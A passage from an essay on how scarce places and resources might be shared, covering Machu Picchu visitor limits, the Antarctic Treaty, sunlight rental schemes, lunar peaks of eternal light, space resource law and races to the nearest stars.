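The fourth principle can fail even at a single site with a gate. Peru's comptroller found that officials left 91,836 visitors to Machu Picchu, the Inca citadel, out of the count for its daily limit in 2024 and 2025, or about 126 a day. Gestión's *Machu Picchu registró sobrecarga hasta el último año* (2026), which reported the finding, also said the overload had damaged the site. Better cameras would not have helped much if the people watching them had no reason to enforce the limit.

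Researchers disagree about how far the lessons of small commons apply to global ones. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that cooperation poses the same basic problem at both scales, while Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, thinks the list of design principles needs some changes for global resources. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues wrote that some of the hardest cases are large resources that depend on international cooperation. Ostrom (2008), in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources*, blamed part of the poor record of managing shared resources on officials who recommend one ideal solution for every resource.

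Global rules have worked best when only a few people needed monitoring. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 stopped the build-up of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only a small number of companies made these chemicals, and they could find substitutes. Agreements on greenhouse gases, which nearly everyone produces, have done much less.

The eighth principle suggests that a world body could set a few limits that are easy to check, such as how much waste heat each region may release and how many outsiders each famous site must admit. The people who live nearby could decide almost everything else.

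### Antarctica

Antarctica, nearly a tenth of Earth's land, is the largest place that states manage together without agreeing on who owns it. Seven countries claim parts of it, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959, neither recognises these claims nor cancels them. While it is in force, nothing a state does there can support a claim, and nobody may make a new one. A country can't gain territory by building a base, so it has little reason to rush to build one. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets its voting members inspect each other's stations at any time.

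In 1988 the members finished negotiating a convention to regulate mining. Australia and France then refused to join it, and in 1991 the members signed an environmental protocol that bans mining. From 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review the ban, but the members can't lift it unless they have binding rules on mining to replace it.

The Antarctic Treaty is good evidence that rivals can regulate a place for decades while leaving ownership unsettled, but weaker evidence that all of humanity could do so. Only 29 states have a vote, and a state that joins later must carry out substantial research in Antarctica to get one, which poor countries can rarely afford. Decisions need consensus, so any voting state can block them. Tour operators land no more than 100 people at a site at once, but there is no limit on the total, and more than 100,000 tourists now visit each year.

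Antarctica was also an unusually easy place to start. It had no native population to remove and no farms to confiscate, and in 1959 nobody could have mined it at a profit. Freezing claims to the Aegean coast would take far more from its owners. The treaty's timing may be the part most worth copying, because states give up claims more readily before technology makes them valuable.

### Taking turns

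Visits are much easier to share than land, but they can still be scarce. According to Andina's *Planning to visit Machu Picchu in 2026?* (2025), Peru admits up to 5,600 people a day to the citadel on the 144 high-season days of 2026 and 4,500 on the other 221. That allows 1.8 million visits a year, so 8.3 billion people would need about 4,600 years to visit once each, more than seven times the citadel's age.

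The wait depends heavily on the limit, and officials have considered very different ones. In 2020 Cusco's culture office recommended a much lower one, according to machupicchu.gob.pe's *machupicchu only will be able to receive a maximum of 2244 visitors*. The culture minister later denied reports of a plan to admit 27,000 a day, as Andina's *Peru to maintain maximum daily capacity of 5,600 visitors at Machu Picchu* describes. The Inca Trail, the old footpath to the site, has its own limit of 500 people a day, according to Inter-American Law Review's *Who Gets to Visit Machu Picchu?*

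| Daily limit | Time for 8.3 billion people to go once |
|---|---|
| 500, on the Inca Trail | 45,000 years |
| 2,244, the 2020 recommendation | 10,100 years |
| 4,500 or 5,600, the 2026 limits | 4,600 years |
| 5,600 all year | 4,100 years |
| 27,000, the plan the minister denied | 840 years |

Peru may soon change the limit on visitors to Machu Picchu. In July, Gestión's *Mincetur adjudica contrato para actualizar estudio de capacidad de carga* (2026) reported that the government had awarded a contract for a 190-day study of how many visitors the site can take. In October, months before the study was due to finish, the tourism minister proposed more space and new kinds of visit to meet demand (Cuadros Concha, 2026, *Mincetur propone ampliar espacios y modelo de visita en Machu Picchu*).

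Longer lives would help less than one might expect. Suppose there are V visits and B births a year, everyone lives for L years, and the population is steady. There are then B × L people alive, and the site has room for V × L visits in a lifetime, so the average person gets

(V × L)/(B × L) = V/B visits

If everyone lived ten times as long and the birth rate stayed the same, each person would still have the same chance of visiting the site, because they would share it with ten times as many others. With about 130 million births a year, there is one visit for every 72 people. Everyone could visit once only if births fell to 1.8 million a year, which is the number of visits the site can take.

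If nobody ever died, population growth of just over 0.02% a year would be enough to lengthen the queue. The UN's projection of ten billion people by 2058 implies growth of almost 0.6% a year.

Even if people stopped ageing and having children, many would die before their turn. If accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the queue would clear in about 2,400 years, and only 52% of the people now alive would have visited.

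This makes the order of visits important. While ageing still kills people, the old and the seriously ill have a strong case for going first, because they may have no other chance and a 20-year-old who gives way to them loses only a little time. People whose ancestors built a place also have a good claim to early visits. Officials could draw lots for everyone else. Peru sells 1,000 tickets a day in person to help local businesses, but this favours people who can afford to travel there.

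If 99% of people were content with a copy of Machu Picchu, the rest could all visit the original within 46 years. People could also visit other places. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, lists more than 1,200 World Heritage sites, and if each could take as many visitors as Machu Picchu, everyone on Earth could visit one about every four years.

### Living there

A resident excludes others far more than a visitor does. Someone who lives in a place for 50 years spends as much time there as about 110,000 visitors who each stay four hours. Residents also need private rooms, and their homes may stand where visitors would like to walk.

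Removing residents to make room for visitors would be wrong if the residents have a right of occupancy, and it could also spoil the place. The historic centre of Venice had about 175,000 residents in 1951 and now has fewer than 50,000. If tourists replaced the rest, visitors would see the same canals and churches but no Venetian community.

The Scottish approach seems better than treating living in a place and visiting it as the same kind of access. Residents could keep their homes while everyone had the right to use the streets, paths and shores, with daily limits where crowds do damage. When a home became empty, officials could lease it by lottery or by an auction in which everyone had equal tokens. There would still be very few chances to move in, especially if residents lived for thousands of years.

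### Leaving 99% of Earth as it is

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes something close to this arrangement. In its picture of 2036, quoted in the critical essay *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, industry occupies special zones, with enormous mines next to city-sized factories, full of robots and without people. Many people live in "arcologies", tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. The remaining 99% of the world is historic and nature preserves, where Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025 but have many more tourists. Most economic activity is moving into space.

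The AI Futures Project presents the effects of its plan as predictions, so it expects the plan to lead to the preserves. The essay's main criticism is that the scenario never explains how the preserves would be created. Protected areas cover 18.43% of the world today, and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030.

One commenter on the essay says AI would make land less scarce, mainly because farming could move indoors. The same discussion includes an estimate that human-level AI or early superintelligence would need at most 1% of Earth's surface, and probably between 0.0001% and 0.1%. This is plausible, since 1% of the land is 1.5 million square kilometres and all the world's mines now cover only around 100,000.

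The essay also asks who would maintain the preserves. If people left for the arcologies, roofs would fall in and paths would disappear. Much of today's conservation relies on small budgets and volunteers. One commenter suggested "more AI", and machines could mend roofs if labour became nearly free. The essay objects that much of what people know about caring for old places isn't written down, and that communities may not want to share it with outsiders. These objections don't show that the work is impossible, but they are a good reason to pay local people to teach or supervise the machines.

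A harder question is who decides which neighbourhood becomes a factory, and what happens to people there who refuse to leave. In the scenario, one family receives a huge sum for land in an industrial zone, but some owners might refuse any price, as the Sioux have done. Yosemite's history is a warning about forced removal. A state militia drove the Ahwahneechee out of the valley in 1851, and after many had returned, park officials cleared their last village there in 1969.

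If the market decided instead, the essay predicts that rich communities would pay for their own preservation and impose their view of history on everyone else. A commenter replied that zoning laws already make inhabited areas much like preserves, at least compared with industrial zones, which would change much faster. This is true of rich suburbs, but it partly supports the criticism, because wealthy homeowners often use zoning most effectively. The essay also calls it dangerous to build arcologies in places chosen to avoid planning rules meant to protect the public.

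Nobody in the discussion proposed a procedure for settling this. The simplest would be to leave every inhabited place as it is unless its residents agree to a change, and to put industry where no one lives. With 99% of the land left alone, people should rarely have to move.

### What an undivided Earth would cost

Keeping Earth whole would barely reduce the supply of abundant goods. Earth has about 1/450 of the mass of the Sun's eight planets and receives a far smaller share of the Sun's light. The loss would be greatest early on, while nearly all mines and factories were still on Earth, because strict limits could slow the growth that is supposed to make everyone rich. Letting industrial zones operate for a few decades and then restoring them could reduce this loss, although restoration would not bring back the original landscape.

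People who wanted land of their own would lose more from common ownership. Each could have had 1.8 hectares to build on, garden and shut other people out of, and extra galaxies may not make up for that. But dividing the land would make it harder to travel. If Earth were split into 8.3 billion square plots, a ten-kilometre walk would cross about 75 of them, and any owner could refuse to let the walker through. Most people would probably rather be able to visit all of Earth than own a tiny piece of it, though nobody seems to have surveyed them on this.

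Preservation can also prevent improvements. Paris looks as it does partly because Baron Haussmann demolished much of the medieval city in the 1850s and 1860s to build wide boulevards. A strict preservation law in 1850 would have kept the old streets and prevented the boulevards that people now want to protect. A city's residents should therefore be able to change it slowly, even if the rest of the world prefers it as it was in 2025.

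### The other inhabitants

Any division of Earth would also affect billions of wild animals, and philosophers disagree about what we owe them. Peter Singer argues that only beings that can feel have interests, so a deer has them but a forest does not. The ecologist Aldo Leopold held that the health of the whole natural community matters for its own sake. The two views differ on cases like the Galápagos Islands, where conservationists killed more than 140,000 goats between 1997 and 2006 because they were destroying the vegetation that giant tortoises depend on. Leopold's view supports the killing fairly easily, whereas on Singer's view the goats' deaths count heavily against it.

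Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals have a right to their territory, much as nations do. If so, people never had the right to divide most of Earth among themselves, and leaving 99% of the land alone would be closer to a duty than a sacrifice.

But wilderness isn't always good for the animals in it. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of those eggs, on average, produce fish that survive to breed. From so many early deaths, some philosophers, including Oscar Horta, conclude that suffering may outweigh happiness in nature. This depends on whether creatures such as newly hatched fish can feel anything, which is very uncertain. Still, the possibility is a reason for trustees to intervene sometimes, when they know how to help. European governments, for example, have nearly eliminated rabies in foxes across much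 of the continent by scattering bait that contains vaccine.

Animals can't attend meetings or bargain over rules, so a commons run by its users would leave them out. A reserve held in trust could name them as beneficiaries. New Zealand did something similar in 2017, when Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two people to speak for it, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori tribes of the river. But if deer were eating a forest's young trees, the forest's guardians would have to decide whether they spoke for the deer or for the forest.

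## How could the Sun's light and the rest of the Solar System be shared?

Nobody lives on the other planets, and as far as anyone knows no animals do either, so people could divide the rest of the Solar System without displacing anyone. Sunlight and metal would be the easiest things to share. An equal share of the Sun's output would be 4.6 × 10^16 watts per person. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) estimates that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter contain about 10^18 tonnes of iron, which is 120 million tonnes per person.

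Places are harder to share than energy or materials, and a rule that works for watts or tonnes can fail for them. Mars has about as much land as Earth, so an equal share would be 1.7 hectares per person, and the Moon would add less than half a hectare. But there is only one Olympus Mons, the giant Martian volcano, and there is little room close to the Sun.

### Renting out the Sun

A 2026 online proposal would give each person an equal share of the Sun's output, about one part in nine billion. People would own watts of power rather than plots of the Sun, because nobody can build on its surface.

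1. Each owner posts the price at which they will rent out their slice.
2. Anyone may collect up to one slice of sunlight, their own, for free.
3. Anyone who collects more must rent the excess. A state agency matches them with the cheapest slice that has no tenant and sends a bill, for $283 in the proposal's example.
4. They have 30 days to pay, which leaves time to negotiate across the outer Solar System. The money goes to the slice's owner.

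A company whose collectors gathered 1,000 slices' worth of light would thus rent 999 from other people. Cheating would be difficult because solar collectors are hard to hide, and the energy they gather ends up as heat, which telescopes can detect.

The proposal's author worries that charging for sunlight too early would discourage investment. A company that captured 1% of the Sun's light would make energy extremely cheap, and the other 99% would still go to waste. But the scheme may do less harm than this suggests. The company would need to rent about 83 million slices, and billions of owners would be competing to supply them, so the price would stay close to zero until demand approached the Sun's whole output.

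The drawback is that hardly anyone would earn much rent until then, and the change could be sudden. Humanity now uses about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 1% of that output in about 38 years and 100% less than seven years later.

The author also points out that if people could choose their tenants, energy companies might hire only workers who rented their slices to them at a discount. Sending every tenant to the cheapest available slice would prevent this. Someone might also run a million copies of themselves to manipulate the market, which is another reason to make copies divide the original person's share.

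Most people could never use a whole slice themselves. One reader suggested letting people commit their sunlight directly to projects they liked, such as making Mars habitable, instead of renting it out. That would give ordinary people more say over what gets built, but popular projects could get far more energy than they needed while useful ones got too little. People who rent out their sunlight can spend the money on a project they like or on something else.

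### Should collectors get a subsidy instead?

*Geogism … In Space!* (Harsimony, 2022) applies Henry George's ideas to space and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about sunlight. Harsimony would have anyone who depletes a store of energy, such as a spinning black hole, pay a fee per unit to fund a dividend for everyone. But a star radiates its energy whether or not anyone collects it. Collectors save energy that would otherwise be lost, so governments might want to subsidise them.

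Sunlight is going to waste today, but that is a better reason to let people collect it for free than to pay them to do it. Companies can sell the energy they collect, so they already have a reason to build collectors. A subsidy makes sense only if other people benefit in ways the companies can't charge for, such as learning from the first designs. It would make no sense once collectors began to shade one another, because the light would no longer be going to waste. In the early years the two plans would differ little, since rents would be close to zero.

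Unlike starlight, matter that isn't used now will still be there later. Harsimony would tax people on the scarce elements they hold, whatever they have built with them, and would focus on the largest mines because nobody could monitor millions of small asteroids. Places could be taxed in proportion to the rent they could bring in, like land on Earth.

### Shade

The 2026 proposal guarantees people their share of the Sun's power, but not a bright place to collect it. Suppose the owners of 99% of the slices rent them to companies with collectors near the Sun. The remaining 1% of the light is enough to give the other owners their full shares, but sunlight beyond those collectors is only a hundredth as bright. At Earth's distance, a person would need 3.4 billion square kilometres of collector to gather a full share, instead of 34 million.

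The companies could compensate people for lost sunlight. If they dimmed the outer Solar System by 20%, people there would need 25% more collector area to get the same amount of power. The companies could build the extra area for them, so they would lose very little.

Earth is different because forests and oceans need the light itself. If inner collectors blocked 1% of the Sun's light in every direction, Earth would cool by about 0.6°C before any feedbacks. Blocking 10% would cool it by 6 or 7°C, making it roughly as cold as in the coldest part of the last ice age.

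Under the proposal, the swarm of collectors would have a gap facing Earth, and anyone who blocked sunlight from reaching an inhabited world would pay heavy fees. The gap would have to be much wider than Earth, because light reaches us from every part of the Sun's face. If the collectors were at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, the gap would be a circle about 1.25 million kilometres across, or 1 part in 2,300 of the sphere around the Sun at that distance. It would also have to follow Earth, so collectors would turn edge-on as they passed through.

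Keeping the gap clear would mean giving up about 0.04% of the Sun's output, equal to the shares of 3.6 million people. Because this is so little, a ban on blocking the gap seems better than a fee, which would let a rich enough company buy the right to dim Earth.

Habitats elsewhere would need some protection too. In England, someone whose windows have had natural light for 20 years can gain a right to keep enough of it. A similar rule in space would protect established communities, but it would also let a few early settlers far from the Sun block much larger projects closer in. If extra collectors would fully make up for the shade, compensating the settlers seems fairer than letting them block the project.

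A flat rent per watt also charges nothing extra for the best orbits. A company at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would pay the same rent as one at Earth's distance but need much less material. If collectors weighed a gram per square metre, it could gather one person's share of sunlight with 340,000 tonnes instead of 34 million. Companies would race for the inner orbits unless they had to pay for position as well. Harsimony suggests auctioning crowded orbits at regular intervals, which would also stop the first arrivals from keeping them forever.

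### One wire on the Moon

*The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) describes how easily someone could take control of a scarce site without claiming to own it. The peaks are ridges and crater rims near the Moon's poles where the Sun almost never sets, because the Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees. They cover about one square kilometre in total. Permanently dark craters nearby may contain ice, so a base on a peak could have both water and nearly constant solar power.

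Suppose a country lays a wire at least 100 metres long along one of these ridges as a radio telescope for observing the Sun without interruption. Nearby electrical equipment would interfere with its signals, and a passing vehicle might knock over its supports. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets other countries visit installations on the Moon, but visitors must take precautions to avoid disrupting normal operations. Nobody could approach the wire without disrupting it, so the country would have the ridge to itself, even though the treaty forbids it to claim territory. Other countries could ask for consultations, but the treaty gives them no way to get a ruling.

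Elvis and colleagues suggest licences that expire or need renewing. They also consider compensating countries that can't reach the Moon, perhaps with a transferable claim on another scarce resource. Critics may object that a country without a space programme loses nothing when someone else occupies a lunar peak. As in Nozick's example of the rare medicine, this objection weakens as more countries become able to reach the peaks themselves.

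Elvis and colleagues thought a new treaty was unlikely, so they also propose informal standards. Researchers would have to show that an experiment's impact was proportionate to its scientific purpose and that they had taken reasonable steps to avoid shutting others out. These standards might embarrass a country that used a cheap telescope as an excuse to hold a ridge, but they wouldn't force it to leave.

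Nuclear reactors could make the peaks much less valuable, because they work just as well in the dark. A US executive order of December 2025 set the goal of putting one on the Moon by 2030 (Perry, Stimers and Nagel, 2025, *White House Releases Executive Order on "Ensuring American Space Superiority"*). But the way the peaks are shared could set a precedent that lasts after they stop being scarce. If the first occupant of a peak can keep everyone else away, companies will expect the same treatment when they reach the orbits near the Sun.

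### Orbits above the equator

Countries already share one valuable orbit. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can always point at it. This *geostationary* orbit is about 265,000 kilometres long, but satellites that use the same frequencies have to keep well apart to avoid interference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, registers the positions, mostly first come, first served.

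Poorer countries feared that the geostationary ring would be full by the time they could launch satellites. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed the parts of the ring above their territory. They argued that Earth's gravity creates the orbit, so it is a natural resource of the countries below it and not part of outer space. The argument was weak because the gravity comes from the whole planet, and other countries rejected it. But the complaint about first come, first served was reasonable, and in the 1980s the ITU reserved some capacity for every member country.

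Reserving orbital positions by country ignores population, the same fault James Bennett saw in giving every country one radio band. But an unrestricted queue can let a country collect rent just because it applied early. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people, had no satellites of its own when it applied for 16 positions in the late 1980s. It kept six after other users objected, and rented them to satellite companies.

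Positions in the ring have not run out, partly because engineers have learned to fit more signals into it and partly because many satellites now use lower orbits. Satellites also wear out, typically after about 15 years, and regulators can then reconsider who should have the position. Collectors around the Sun might repair themselves indefinitely, so licences for them would need a fixed end date.

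### The Apollo landing sites

The six places on the Moon where Apollo astronauts landed between 1969 and 1972 are scarce because of that history. The United States still owns the equipment they left there, since the Outer Space Treaty lets countries keep ownership of objects they launch. But nobody owns the ground or the footprints in it.

In 2011 NASA asked visitors to stay at least 75 metres from the Apollo 11 lander and 225 metres from Apollo 17's, and to land at least two kilometres from any of the sites. A US law passed in 2020 requires NASA's partners on lunar missions to agree to follow such guidelines, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

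Protecting the sites would take almost no land from other users. Six circles, each with a radius of two kilometres, cover 75 square kilometres, about two millionths of the Moon's surface. The Soviet and Chinese landing sites deserve the same protection. But someone other than the country that landed there should draw the boundaries. Otherwise, countries could use historic sites to keep others away from valuable ground, as they could with the wire.

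### Leaving seven-eighths alone

Small protected circles don't limit how much of the Solar System people use overall. Elvis and Milligan propose that, as long as the economy keeps growing exponentially, humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the exploitable planets, moons, asteroids and comets. The rest would be wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine. The rule leaves out the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter, whose strong gravity could make its material too costly to extract.

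Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because exponential growth would quickly use up the rest. A mining industry that uses an eighth of the resources needs only three more doublings to use all of them. World iron and steel production grew about a thousandfold between 1800 and 1994, which is ten doublings of about 20 years each, or 3.5% a year. If mining in space grew at that rate, they calculate that it would reach the one-eighth mark after about 400 years, leaving only 60 years to stop the growth.

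The limit would still let people use an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron, which is 15 million tonnes per person, enough for about 2,000 Eiffel Towers each. In total, that is more than a million times Earth's known iron reserves. One could reasonably object that a rule for the year 2400 can wait, but Elvis and Milligan reply that limits are easier to agree on before anyone has invested in breaking them.

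With transformative AI, the deadline could come much sooner. In the table, asteroid mining starts at 2.2 billion tonnes of iron a year, roughly the weight of iron ore mined on Earth in 2016. If mining then grows by 3.5% a year, the deadline comes after about 420 years, close to Elvis and Milligan's figure.

| Growth in mining | One-eighth gone after | Time left before it is all gone |
|---|---|---|
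| 3.5% a year | 420 years | 60 years |
| 10% a year | 160 years | 22 years |
| Doubling every year | 25 years | 3 years |
| Doubling every three months | 7 years | 9 months |

Nobody knows whether self-building factories could double every year for decades, and they might run short of energy or good ore first. But if they could, a limit of an eighth would give too little warning. Sixty years' notice would be impossible, because 60 years before the iron ran out, people would have used less than one tonne of it. A limit of one-thousandth would give ten years' notice and still let people use 12,000 times Earth's known iron reserves.

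Elvis and Milligan reject limits below an eighth because small errors in estimating growth become large errors in predictions so many doublings ahead. These errors make it hard to predict when people will reach a limit, but they matter much less for enforcing one, which only requires counting what people have already used.

Mining further out would not extend growth for long. They estimate that the icy bodies beyond Neptune would allow three more doublings, and the distant cloud of comets around the Solar System another four. If mining doubled every year, those seven doublings would take seven years. A ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star.

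The rule also gives little guidance on which places to leave alone. An eighth of the Moon's surface is nearly five million square kilometres, so people could occupy every peak of eternal light and every Apollo site and stay far below the limit. Elvis and Milligan recognise this and would allow stronger protection for unique places. They would measure use by area on planets and large moons and by mass for most asteroids, and let people use more in one place if they used less elsewhere. Iron from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double to encourage mining elsewhere. Such trades suit ordinary asteroids, but leaving a million small ones alone wouldn't make up for destroying a unique place such as Olympus Mons.

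### What the law says

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation", by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. This clearly prevents a country from annexing Mars. It is less clear whether the article prevents a company from owning iron it digs out of an asteroid. People who think the company can own the iron often point out that a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea.

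Article 11 of the Moon Agreement (1979) is much more restrictive. It calls the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and bars anyone from owning the ground or the resources in it. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up rules for sharing the benefits. The agreement also covers the other planets and the asteroids. Only 18 countries had joined by January 2024, when Saudi Arabia withdrew, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

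The United States took the opposite approach to materials. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) describes a 2015 US law that supported American citizens' right to recover space resources commercially but disclaimed any ownership of celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. A 2020 US executive order stated that the country does not regard space as a global commons.

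Later that year the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that more than 60 countries have now accepted. The accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for *safety zones*, areas around a base or a mine where other countries should give notice and coordinate before approaching. The zones are supposed to be temporary and no larger than the activity requires, and they don't give anyone title to the ground.

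But a safety zone could have much the same effect as the wire. A zone with a radius of one kilometre covers about three square kilometres, three times the combined area of all the peaks of eternal light. The peaks are scattered, so one zone couldn't cover them all, but a few well-placed zones could cover the best ones. The zones are temporary, but one could last for centuries if its base stayed open that long.

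The UN's space committee agreed in 2021 to set up a working group on space resources. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the group has been refining non-binding principles since March 2025 and published a consolidated draft in September 2026. The group planned up to six meetings before the committee's legal experts meet again in April 2027. The work has already taken five years, longer than the three that Elvis and Milligan's rule would leave if mining doubled every year.

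Countries have disagreed about ownership of materials in particular. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) records a possible clause from October 2025, which some delegations did not accept, stating that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. The preamble in UNOOSA's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* left open whether space itself is "the province of all humankind" or only its exploration and use. This could matter because sharing the freedom to use a place gives people a weaker claim than sharing the place itself.

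On 3 November 2026 President Trump used similar language in a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026). It calls the Solar System and everything beyond it "the province of all humans", then declares them "open to exploration, development, use, and the establishment of a permanent presence" by Americans, in keeping with US law and the country's international obligations (full text in Cowing, 2026, *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*).

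In *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (Smith, 2026), Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, says the phrase is consistent with the Outer Space Treaty and does not make space a global commons in the legal sense. Smith notes that the proclamation provides no directions or funding. Cowing asks what it adds to decades-old treaties.

| Source | Extracted materials | Places |
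|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | No explicit rule on who owns them | No country can claim territory |
| Moon Agreement | Parties must agree how to share the benefits | Nobody can own the ground |
| US law of 2015 | Americans can own and sell what they extract | No ownership of celestial bodies |
| Artemis Accords | Extraction is not in itself appropriation | Temporary safety zones, without title |
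| UN draft principles | Countries have disagreed about ownership | Non-binding, still under negotiation |
| 2026 proclamation | Open to "development" and "use", with no new ownership rule | Americans may settle permanently, but cannot claim territory for their country |

None of these documents limits how much sunlight anyone may collect or decides who gets an orbit close to the Sun. They also don't make clear how staying in a place forever differs from owning it. The proclamation encourages Americans to settle permanently in places that their country may not claim, but doesn't say what should happen if other people want the same site. Countries would need to agree on that before the first families arrive, because the settlers' children may have a right of occupancy.

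## Who should get the nearest stars, and when?

Agreeing on rules before anyone leaves matters even more for other stars than for Mars, because people on Earth would wait years to learn what the settlers were doing. It is less obvious why people would compete for the nearest stars, since most of the 336 systems within 33 light-years contain only dim red stars, and the galaxy has billions more like them.

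### What is nearness worth?

The owner of a near star can start using it sooner, exchange messages with Earth faster, and use it as a base for going further. The table shows the first two advantages. It doesn't include the time ships need to speed up and slow down.

| Distance | Trip at a tenth of light speed | Trip at half light speed | Message to Earth and reply | Share of a million-year life spent on the slower trip |
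|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light-years | 40 years | 8 years | 8 years | 0.004% |
| 30 light-years | 300 years | 60 years | 60 years | 0.03% |
| 1,000 light-years | 10,000 years | 2,000 years | 2,000 years | 1% |

Someone with 80 years left would spend half of them on the slower trip to the nearest star, and would die long before reaching the others. But if they expected to live a million years, choosing the nearest star over one 1,000 light-years away would give them only 1% more time at their destination, or 0.2% more with the faster ship.

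Impatient people would still care how soon they reach a star. If someone values each year 1% less than the year before, a star they reach in 40 years is worth 67% as much to them as one they could have today, and a star they reach in 300 years is worth 5%. But that person would also care very little about anything more than a thousand years away, so they would see little point in living for a million years.

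Long lives do less to make up for slow conversation. In a million years, someone at the nearest star could send Earth a message and get a reply 125,000 times, while someone 1,000 light-years away could do so only 500 times. Even at the nearest star, the eight-year wait for a reply would feel like 8,000 years to a digital person who thought a thousand times as fast as we do.

The value of a nearby star as a base depends on who else is racing. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines two groups heading for a star 200 light-years away. The richer group flies at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group, at 55%, would take about 360 years to fly there directly. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and pools their energy for a faster trip, it arrives first, after 214 years.

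That result assumes the poorer group can use each new star's resources immediately. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that this would take about 40 years. A delay that long would make the poorer group lose, though it would hardly matter in a race of two million light-years. The richer group could also settle the near stars first, and Sandberg considers it a major mistake not to.

A near star's economic advantage is mostly temporary. A colony that arrives early has a head start, but if its energy use doubles every year, it will be using all of its star's light within decades. Later colonies at other stars could then catch up.

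The sentimental part may last much longer. People with good eyesight could see the Sun on a dark night from up to about 55 light-years away. Some people would also love to live around the first star that humans reached.

Long lives make the strategic value of a near star more important, because anyone who uses the star to gain lasting control over routes or territory can benefit from that control for longer. But people can have the sentimental value without the strategic value, for example if a family has the right to live at Alpha Centauri but not to launch fleets from it.

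### First come, first served

Whoever reaches a star first will probably get to keep it by default. This rule would reward people for making a costly and dangerous journey, but the philosopher Will MacAskill, who calls it "seizers keepers" in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), thinks it is very unlikely to be the best one.

A first-come rule might not reward effort much. Sandberg finds that if two groups start together with equally good technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources reaches every star first, because it can send the same ships at higher speed. The weaker group's best hope is to surprise its rival, so the rule would encourage secret launches.

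The first to leave may also not be the first to arrive. If a ship travels a distance L at speed v₁, a faster ship that leaves d years later at speed v₂ overtakes it when

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

If a ship leaves for a star 4 light-years away at a tenth of light speed, a rival travelling at half light speed can leave up to 32 years later and still arrive first. For a star 30 light-years away, the rival can wait 240 years, and for one 1,000 light-years away, 8,000 years. People heading for distant stars therefore have good reason to wait for better engines, while those heading for the nearest ones have to hurry. A first-come rule would cause the most frantic race for the nearest stars, which are also the scarcest.

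In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how such a race might develop. In his model, colonists settle a star, build up resources there and send out more ships. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. The fastest colonies leave descendants at the next stars, so after enough generations everyone at the frontier comes from a line of colonists who cared above all about staying in front. They grow quickly at each star and spend their resources on launches, but so many ships fail that on average only one from each star founds a new colony.

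Hanson compares the race among colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly spares the thick trunks. Colonists would use the resources they can exploit quickly to keep racing, and anyone left behind would try to catch up instead of building something that lasts.

This warning applies more to the distant frontier than to the nearest stars, because the selection Hanson describes takes many generations of colonies, and a ship could cross the first 33 light-years in one trip. That selection also depends on nobody enforcing property rights. Hanson (2008) accepts in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

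The race might not waste much either. The Solar System could fuel ships travelling at 87% of light speed, and Sandberg calculates that ships travelling extremely close to light speed would need fuel from a region only about 460 times as wide as the slower ships would need. Colonists who want to build good societies could also race first and build them later. If carrying the instructions for building them slowed the ships by a trillionth, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

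Sandberg makes an exception for rivals who have reached the same top speed. They might launch huge numbers of extra ships, each with a small chance of arriving first.

### When a lead becomes permanent

A stronger objection to first come, first served is that the winner may be decided before any ship leaves. Suppose two groups collect sunlight around the Sun, and each doubles its collectors at the same rate until all the light is claimed. Their shares then depend on how many doublings ahead the leader was.

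| Leader's head start | Leader's share of the Sun | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling | 67% | 33% |
| Three doublings | 89% | 11% |
| Five doublings | 97% | 3% |
| Ten doublings | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If collectors doubled every year, a five-year lead would be enough to take almost everything. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, estimates that if someone started with $500 million and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

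Jordan Stone compares two ways of trying to take over the galaxy. One group heads straight for Alpha Centauri to build solar collectors there, while the other builds them around the Sun first. The first group needs lasers to push its ship, and perhaps to slow it down at the other end. Once the second group dominates the Solar System, it could block the beam, and the ship would fly past its destination. The second group could then send many faster ships of its own.

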